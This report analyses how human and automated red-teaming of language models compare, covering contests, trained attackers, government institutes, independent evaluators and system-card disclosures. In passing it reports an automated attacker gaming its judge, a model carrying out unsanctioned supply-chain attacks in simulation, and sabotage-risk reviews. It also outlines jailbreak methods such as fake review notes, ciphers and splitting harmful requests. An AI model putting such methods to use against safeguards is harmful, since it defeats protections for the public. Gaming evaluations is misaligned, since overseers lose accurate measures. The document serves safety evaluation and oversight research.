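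The most serious problem is that users chose their own method. Those who wrote attack programs were probably more skilled in security and more determined than those who didn't. Mulla and colleagues discuss a related bias. Users have little reason to automate a challenge that takes two minutes by hand, so automation appears mostly on harder ones. That should lower automation's overall success rate, which makes its lead more impressive. Automated users also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the lead does not come from their picking easier ones. But several challenges had only a few automated users, and comparing results challenge by challenge doesn't remove differences in skill and persistence.

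The same bias affects speed comparisons. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, while successful automated users took 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues partly attribute this gap to human intuition, but a large gap is expected because users who solve a challenge quickly by hand have no reason to automate.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and then use software to test variations on them. The advice is sensible, but their data do not directly support it. Users who combined manual and automated work on a challenge succeeded in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. Perhaps many people in the first group turned to automation after getting stuck. Researchers would have to assign methods at random to find out whether the combination works better.

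### A public contest and a search program

Simple programs are far more reliable than people at fooling image classifiers, while the best attacks in ordinary computer security still depend mostly on human ingenuity. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers had treated language models too much like image classifiers, by relying on fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

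More than 500 people took part in the study's online prompt-injection contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The researchers also ran a search program on the same kind of task. A language model proposed new attacks based on earlier ones and the target's responses, and a second model rated each attack from 1 to 10. The contest and the program can be compared directly in the 29 scenarios they shared, each a combination of a model, a task and in most cases a defence.

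| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contest participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |

This comparison is better than the previous two because the targets and goals matched and both sides could see how the agent responded. The benchmark's automatic check determined whether an attack had worked. To earn points, contest participants also had to let the agent finish its legitimate task. The program did not face this requirement, and the researchers ignored it for the comparison.

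The difference between the people's 100% and the program's 69% is still mostly due to the number of attackers. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and one success was enough. The program had a single run of at most 800 queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues think it would have done much better with several independent runs, because its results varied widely between runs.

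The comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three people tried every scenario. The best of them broke about two more scenarios than the program did, and the other two broke fewer than the program. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. In late 2025, one run of a good search program was roughly as effective as one dedicated contest participant, but it had not replaced a crowd of them.

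In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues explain why they find such comparisons difficult. Contest participants range from experts to beginners who send the same text over and over, so an average understates how good the best of them are. Counting attempts is no better, because a program can make attempts much faster than a person can. The contest's own results show how misleading a human success rate can be. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard in place. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had found one kept submitting shorter versions of it.

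Another automated attacker in the study learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it, so a high score was little evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand for this kind of trick, and any comparison that relies on an automatic judge needs the same check. Human testers also exploit graders, as the most successful ones did in Anthropic's 2025 bounty.

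### OpenAI's trained attacker

The programs of 2024 and 2025 mostly used general-purpose models or simple search methods. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker that OpenAI had trained specifically for the job. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and rewarded it for successful attacks on a group of other models, while training those models to resist the attacks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new approaches. Its training used about as much computing as the equivalent stage for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

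OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the prompt-injection contest that Gray Swan had run with several developers. OpenAI's web post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios, "compared to 13% for humans".

Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the original contest, report that participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any model. As a group, participants must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in more than a third of the scenarios they tried, so the 13% is more likely to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues also describe the measure as an average. If so, OpenAI compared the attack that its software chose for each scenario, after practice, with a typical human attack. GPT-Red would still have done better than the whole group unless participants broke more than 84% of scenarios,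 but the gap would be smaller than the post suggests.

Practice made a large difference. GPT-Red could send trial attacks to the target, read everything the agent did in response and revise. Its tool could also return ratings from AI judges and the target's probability of producing particular words. Contest participants saw only the agent's response to each attempt. They also had less time with this target, GPT-5.1, because the organisers added it partway through, and it received the fewest attempts of any model. The post does not say whether GPT-Red, like most contest participants, had to make the agent conceal what it had done.

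In one control, ordinary GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack with no access to the target and did about as well as the human average. Its success rate rose considerably when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red, with the same access and special training, did better still. So the gap between GPT-Red and people comes partly from feedback and partly from training. In another experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each reply worked better than making the same number of separate attempts.

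Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it never generates. They also say that it has had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. The contest did not test the conversational skill that gave people their lead in the Scale AI study.

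### Anthropic's 24 comparisons

Anthropic has made the strongest published claim that software can now outdo a large group of people at finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The method was to target the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It reports in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past safety goals, that it met the goal on 6 October.

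The human attacks came from bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The bounties covered eight forbidden questions and three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. For each combination, Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submission. The system won in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

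Some of the conditions for a fair comparison were clearly met. Both sides attacked the same classifiers with the same questions, and Anthropic used the best human result instead of an average, which is a much harder standard than the one OpenAI seems to have used. Twenty-three wins and a tie are also far too consistent to be luck. Unequal conditions could still have produced them, and the announcement, which is one paragraph long, leaves out most of what a reader would need to check:

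- It gives no computing cost and no number of queries. It is also unclear whether the 24 to 48 hours cover all 24 combinations or each one separately.
- It does not describe the feedback. An internal system could have had access to the classifiers' scores, while a bounty hunter might learn only that a request had failed.
- It does not name the judge, explain how the judge scored the attacks or say by how much the system won.
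- It does not describe the range of techniques. The system might have found 24 different attacks or used one attack 24 times.
- It does not say how many people took part in the bounties, how skilled they were or what they could earn.

The bounties also ended almost four weeks before Anthropic declared the goal met, so the system could have started from the best human submissions and improved on them. That would still be useful to Anthropic, but it would be a different achievement from finding the attacks independently. It is unclear from the announcement which of these the system did.

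The payment rules may have limited how well people did, as in Anthropic's first classifier bounty. If the 2026 bounties also gave testers little reason to improve an answer that had already earned the reward, the best human submission shows what people needed to do to get paid, while software can keep going until its score stops rising. The times are also hard to compare, because the weeks or months of bounty time include hours when nobody was working, and the automated system's 24 to 48 hours exclude the work of building it.

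The range of techniques matters most for Anthropic's test of whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty. Suppose bounty hunters found ten separate weaknesses and the software found one that worked better than any of them. The software would win all 24 comparisons, but a developer that fixed only its finding would leave the other ten weaknesses open. Anthropic judged that its system passed the test and may have counted distinct weaknesses in doing so, but the published figures compare only the best attack in each case. They also cover only biological weapons, although the original goal included chemical ones.

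Anthropic wrote on 19 October that it planned a more detailed blog post. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which tracks the company's current goals, still listed the post as planned. Until those details are public, the result is good evidence that Anthropic's system can produce stronger attacks on a fixed set of questions than its bounty did, but weak evidence that the system can replace the bounty.

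UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* also supports the general claim that software can defeat such classifiers. It reports that a fully automated attack, which took months to develop, defeated Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers had largely withstood the public challenge of February 2025.

### Fixed goals and open-ended search

By late 2026, automated attackers have the advantage over humans when the target and goal are already chosen, success can be judged automatically, and the attacker can try many times. Examples include hiding instructions in a particular document to trigger a particular action and getting past a classifier on a set list of questions. The advantage is probably real despite the unequal conditions, because the two most recent comparisons come from different companies, cover different kinds of attack, and both favour software by a wide margin. Automated attackers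 are now the better choice for a developer that wants to retest every new version of a model against known dangers.

The evidence is thinner for long conversations. People easily beat automated attackers in 2024, but those attackers could send only one message. None of the later comparisons repeats that test with a modern automated attacker that can hold a conversation, and OpenAI lists multi-turn attacks among those on which GPT-Red has had less training. These studies therefore don't show whether people still lead in long conversations.

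Automated attacks also depend on a lot of human work. OpenAI's researchers built the training environments for GPT-Red and decided what counted as a valid attack. Nasr and colleagues edited the instructions for their search program by hand and chose which attack to use on each defence. These comparisons are therefore between people who attack a model directly and people who build software to do it. Building the software takes rarer skills, but the finished software can be reused with little effort.

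A developer that mainly wants to know whether a defence holds can pool attacks from humans and automated attackers. This is a stricter test than using either alone, because the defence has to withstand whichever attack works best. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks and also ran two automated attackers. They pooled the successful attacks from all three sources and replayed them against every model in that part of the study. On a set of banking tasks, the defence cut the worst-case attack success rate from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

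Many researchers still expect people to be better at finding new kinds of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, call manual red-teaming critical for discovering new ways to attack. The comparisons offer little direct evidence for this. People in the 2025 contest broke nine scenarios that the search program did not, but they did so by achieving goals the researchers had set, and more runs of the program might have broken some of those scenarios too. The Scale AI testers found that defences failed over several turns, a weakness the automated attacks could not have found because they sent only one message.

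The evidence on new techniques is just as unclear. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. But people in the Gray Swan contest used the same idea in thousands of attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red seems to have found it independently, and it isn't clear whether the software or the contestants found it first.

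None of these studies could have settled the question, because all of them gave both sides a list of goals. The surprising failures that human testers have found, such as GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice, were not on anyone's list. To compare people and software at this kind of work, researchers would have to give both the same system and the same budget without saying what to look for. Judges who did not know which side each finding came from would then group the findings by kind of failure and count the kinds that only one side had found. Such a study would cost more than the existing ones, because no automatic judge can check for a failure that nobody has described. It would also address the main remaining argument for paying people to attack models.

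## Tests by government institutes and independent evaluators

In much of the testing described so far, the developer paid the testers, chose the forbidden questions and decided what to publish. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators depend less on developers, but few are independent in every respect. Their independence depends on who pays them, who sets the questions, what access the testers get and who may publish the results.

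The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. FAR.AI is a research nonprofit. METR, also a nonprofit, studies whether AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. Gray Swan, the company behind the competitions on AI agents, also sells security testing.

| Tester | Funding | Who sets the questions | Access | Who publishes |
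|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted firms | The developer | Mostly the developer | Varies, sometimes includes details of the safeguards | Mostly the developer |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Governments | The institutes, often using the developer's policies or requests | Unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, live classifier results | Both the institutes and the developer |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Nonprofit | FAR.AI | The ordinary API | FAR.AI |
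| Gray Swan's tracker | A company that also sells tests to developers | Gray Swan | Released models | Gray Swan |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | METR, often starting from Anthropic's own risk reports | Similar to an employee's | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Nonprofits and companies | Assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Within the agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

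A publicly funded evaluator may still test a model against criteria set by its developer. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, OpenAI supplied the forbidden requests. The institute's biological tests in 2025 used the definition of misuse in OpenAI's policies. Such tests are a reasonable way to check whether a company enforces its own rules, but they cannot show whether those rules cover the right dangers.

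Testers also tend to give up some independence in return for access. The institutes can examine unreleased safeguards only because developers let them. FAR.AI can publish a ranking without anyone's permission, but it has only the access a paying customer has. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers with no agreement at all lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he is arguing partly on behalf of people in his own position.

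The institutes publish findings under their own names. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, the institute's main public report on safeguards does not name the models it jailbroke, and several of the most detailed accounts of its jailbreaks come from the developers.

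### Joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

On 12 September 2025, both companies described what the two institutes had found in their systems. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) covers tests of several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic gave the institutes details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. It also provided versions of its models with all, some or none of the protections, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer.

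Government testers found they could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. They disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, which led Anthropic to improve its detection of hidden content. They also split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic changed its filters. After one universal jailbreak encoded the whole harmful exchange, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than block only that attack. The testers later built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

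The redesign is the best evidence that this testing led to more than individual patches. Anthropic describes the kinds of weakness found, but not how long each attack took or which institute found it, so readers cannot tell from its account how hard the weaknesses were to find.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. At first, CAISI thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

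A narrower test would miss this failure, because someone testing only the software might have dismissed the two flaws and someone testing only the model would not have looked for them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, so this expert human exercise was partly automated.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, based on manual and automated attacks. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. Some of the weaknesses UK AISI found were simple configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without a moderation check. Testing only the model or only a classifier would not have revealed them.

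UK AISI had advantages that a criminal would not have. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks still existed, but developing one set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing, an improvement that a count of successful jailbreaks would not measure.

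### Measuring safeguards in hours of expert work

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. Because a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish between systems that all fail, the institute also reports how long an expert needed to find an attack.

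| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| The same model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes (anyone can download the weights) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) |

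The widely reported 40-fold difference comes from the first row. The two attacks had similar success rates, 98% on the earlier model and 89% on the later one. The expert broke the earlier model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. The 40-fold figure therefore partly reflects the difference between looking up a known method and developing a new one. Requiring a new attack is still a real improvement, because most attackers can copy a known method but few can invent one.

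The ratio of 40 is very uncertain because it comes from a single pair of times, 10 minutes and 7 hours. If an expert's chance of success per hour is constant for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Having several experts work separately on each model would narrow this range greatly. UK AISI presents the pair to illustrate progress at some companies, not as an average, and says that safeguards for other systems and other kinds of misuse have improved much less.

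UK AISI reports the time one skilled attacker needed to succeed. The thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounty reports are the combined time of hundreds of people, most of whom never came close to succeeding, so the figures are not comparable. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that a high success rate does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

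UK AISI found little sign that more capable models are safer by default, as was also the case in the later prompt-injection competition. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition. UK AISI concludes that how strong safeguards are depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them, which is consistent with the large gap between developers in its own tests.

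### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI confirms that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

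The same card reports that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from OpenAI's separate external testing campaigns. That result does not cover the institute's attack, the one jailbreak known to have worked on every request. Readers have only OpenAI's statement that it made changes after that attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to that point, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks on them. They also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

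OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before release. It also reports that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, but says it had fixed everything found by four private firms, which began testing in early June. Both the institute and the firms could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live decisions, so better access alone probably does not explain why the institute's results were less reassuring. OpenAI does not give enough detail to tell whether the institute's testers were more skilled or had more time, or whether the firms' attacks were easier to block.

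The institute's special access also makes it hard to judge the risk to the public from "within hours". An outside attacker would have lacked the exact policy wording and live feedback, and would have risked a ban. The result does show that blocking each reported attack had not removed the underlying weakness. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It cited internal and external tests, retests against previously discovered jailbreaks and new automated attacks.

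### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack in dollars instead of expert hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models of four developers in June and July 2026. They split jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 components, such as a fictional document, a false claim of authority or a text encoding. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

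The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. Anthropic's bounties used far fewer questions but required an answer to all of them.

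| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last column gives average costs for Grok and Gemini, which FAR.AI jailbroke, and a statistical lower bound of $14,000 for the other two models, on which no attack worked. The bound does not mean that anyone could break those models for $14,000, and it partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. The gap between the two pairs of models is clear, but the exact ratio between $58 and $14,000 is not very informative.

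The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build it or search by hand. An expert would need fewer attempts. Of the attacks the red-teamer chose, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones.

Most of the work was automated, although the expert had a large effect on the results. An AI model drafted the harmful requests, and two outside specialists reviewed each of the 180 requests that were more technical. Another AI model scored the replies. To check the scoring, five FAR.AI staff members labelled 600 replies by hand. Because nobody held a live conversation with a target or revised an attack after reading its reply, the test measures resistance to a large set of prepared attacks rather than to a person who adapts their attacks.

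The expert's and the random search's success rates rose and fell together across models and areas, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. But the expert had to use the same 67 components and spread the attacks evenly over the 23 main strategies. An expert free to invent new methods might have found different weaknesses.

The automatic judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people had identified. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the measured threshold of 75%. In biology, where the judge missed about a third, even an attack that succeeded on every request would fall short. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, since ten attacks reached the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the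 counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, especially in biology, so the finding of none in biology for Grok 4.5 is less reassuring.

FAR.AI's announcement makes a stronger claim than the technical report supports. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every area tested. The technical report gives $58 as the cost of an attack universal in at least one area. Even the expert's 500 attacks included none that was universal in biology.

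UK AISI's testing is the most useful check on the leaderboard. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round so far. The results are compatible because OpenAI had by then worked to block the institute's specific attacks, and FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target's replies. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and says that passing it does not make a model secure.

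### Gray Swan as contractor and publisher

Gray Swan publishes the broadest public record of these tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, it covered 78 models and 17 benchmarks, on subjects including jailbreaks, prompt injection and cheating by AI agents. The company's researchers write the tests, and many of the attacks come from its public competitions. For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

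| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores let readers compare developers that describe their own safeguards in different ways. However, an attacker who can try repeatedly will do better than the scores indicate. The newest model reports also contain between 8 and 16 results each, so two models may not have faced the same tests.

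Gray Swan also works for the companies it scores. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and in *Research-First AI Security* it advertises both tests that attack AI systems and products that protect them in use. On 2 December, the tracker added prompt-injection results for a version of the Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is the name of Gray Swan's defence product, so the company seems to be scoring its own product on its own test.

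Gray Swan has reasons to avoid embarrassing its customers and to make safety problems look serious enough to require its products. The first incentive could raise scores and the second could lower them, but there is no evidence that either has done so. The company has an independence policy and says it publishes every result, which would make it harder to hide a bad one. It keeps the test questions private for a good reason, to prevent developers from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests to check for bias.

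### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some evaluators work much more closely with their staff. These evaluators look at more than jailbreaks. METR's recent reviews, for example, concern the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise act against the developer's wishes. But like any outside testers with privileged access, these evaluators may not be able to publish the evidence behind their conclusions.

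METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after receiving an unredacted copy, and commented on what the public version left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence.

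In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, unless it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers who cannot see the withheld material can learn from someone who has seen it whether it matters.

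In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing a report. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask an organisation to delay publication.

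METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment shows why redactions matter. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its wishes was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

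Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The public learned that the examples mattered only because METR could see them and was allowed to say how they changed its view. Letting a developer redact a report does limited harm if the evaluator can still publish that conclusion. Delaying publication may do more harm, because a warning about a model's safeguards is much less useful once the model has been on sale for several months.

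## What developers' safety reports disclose and leave out

To judge a red-teaming result, a reader needs to know who tested the model, how many people took part, what expertise they had, how long they worked, which version of the model they attacked and with which safeguards, what instructions they followed, who decided what counted as success and how, what the testers found, and what the developer changed afterwards. Omitting even one of these details can make a result very hard to interpret. A finding of "no universal jailbreak", for example, could come from a beginner working for an afternoon or a team of specialists working for a month.

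Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models at the start of September 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. The table applies the nine questions to two sets of tests from each card. "Not stated" means the part of the card describing the tests does not answer the question.

| Question | Anthropic: contractors' cyber tests | Anthropic: biology and chemistry experts | OpenAI: jailbreak tests | OpenAI: expert-led cyber assessments |
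|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan's software | A panel of specialists | Automated attackers, including GPT-Red | Astra itself, supervised by OpenAI's experts |
| How many people | Not stated | Three chemists; no total in the text | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Expertise | Not stated | Virology, biosecurity, chemical and biological defence | Does not apply | "Experts", with no detail |
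| How long | About 74 hours for Trajectory Labs; not stated for the others | Not stated | Results given by number of attempts | 41 hours for a browser, up to 12 for an operating system |
| Version and safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | Astra without its production safeguards | Astra in OpenAI's standard coding tool; safeguards not stated |
| Instructions | Tasks described, wording not given | Develop catastrophic scenarios with the model | Jailbreak earlier GPT models (fixed set) | Supervise, but offer no ideas |
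| Who judged, and how | Anthropic reviewed Trajectory Labs' transcripts | The experts, on a published scale | Whether a reply could help cause harm; judge not named | The experts checked the results |
| What they found | 11 candidate breaks, none of which Anthropic accepted | No rating at the level of a world-leading expert | Astra resisted more attacks than earlier models | Working attacks on both targets |
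| What changed | Not stated | Anthropic kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5 | OpenAI trained Astra against some of the attackers | OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers |

Both companies say a fair amount about their software and their results. They say much less about the people who did the testing.

### The contractors' tests of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked on the same tasks they had used for two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Trajectory Labs made 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, or about one every 41 seconds. Few people could write requests and read the replies at that speed for long. Software probably sent many of them, since an agent can make dozens of requests after a single human instruction. If so, even the most clearly human test in this part of the card was partly automated.

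It is also unclear whether the 74 hours are the combined hours of everyone involved or the time during which a team was at work. If a team of four worked for 74 hours, the total would be almost 300 hours of human effort. Anthropic does not report how many testers there were or how experienced they were.

Anthropic describes 10a Labs' testing in even less detail. The firm ran more than 6,700 "automated and manual prompts", but Anthropic does not say how many were manual. Without that number, readers can't tell whether this was an automated test with some human help, with perhaps 50 prompts written by people, or one of the larger human tests of the year, with perhaps 5,000. 10a Labs reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks" and that it could not get any output usable as a weapon. Anthropic does not say how many hours the work took or describe the attempts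 that came closest to succeeding.

Gray Swan's test was entirely automated. Its attacking system, Shade, first tried 24 scenarios that each contained one file of code with a known flaw. Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working exploit. Shade then tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers can help defenders as well as attackers. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% on similar questions. Anthropic does not report how many attempts Shade made at each question.

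These results also depend on what Anthropic's policy allows. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code for any user, which the safeguards on Fable 5 were designed to block. Shade's successes in identifying flaws therefore broke no rule in September, though they might have counted as failures in June. The number of breaks in successive cards is directly comparable only if the policy stayed the same.

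### How 11 candidate breaks became none

The 11 candidate breaks that Trajectory Labs reported were spread over four tasks, and Anthropic rejected them for different reasons.

| Sessions | What happened | Why Anthropic did not count it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 identified and patched the flaw | Its policy permits this |
| 6 | Testers split the job into innocent-looking requests but got no working exploit | Each request was permitted, and the attack failed |
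| 3 | Testers split the job, and a weaker model assembled an exploit from the material | The weaker model supplied the critical steps |
| 1 | Fable 5.1 wrote some components and ran the script that combined them; a weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target | The weaker model supplied the critical step |

Anthropic is clearly right about the first session and probably right about the next six, but the last four are harder to judge. Anthropic argues, among other things, that testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal, and that the safeguards blocked requests that did state the goal. But a competent attacker would hide the goal to avoid being blocked. OpenAI includes this method in its description of the threat from Astra, warning that users can combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole.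 A developer that defined the threat this way could reasonably have recorded the last four sessions as partial breaks.

Anthropic's better argument is that Fable 5.1 added little. In three of the sessions it provided generic, defensive or educational material, and the fourth concerned Log4Shell, a flaw well known since 2021. All the successful approaches took a lot of manual work and applied only to the specific task.

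Anthropic expects that the weaker model would do as well unaided. Trajectory Labs or Anthropic could easily have tested this by giving that model the same four tasks. Anthropic's decision would be hard to dispute if the model had produced all four exploits, but any failure would mean that Fable 5.1 had contributed something that mattered. The card reports no such test, so whether Fable 5.1 made a difference in the four sessions is best treated as unresolved.

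Anthropic still deserves credit for this passage, which gives readers enough information to disagree with its decision. It could have truthfully written only that testers found no universal jailbreak, and nobody outside would have known about the 11 candidates.

### What "no critical-severity jailbreak" leaves open

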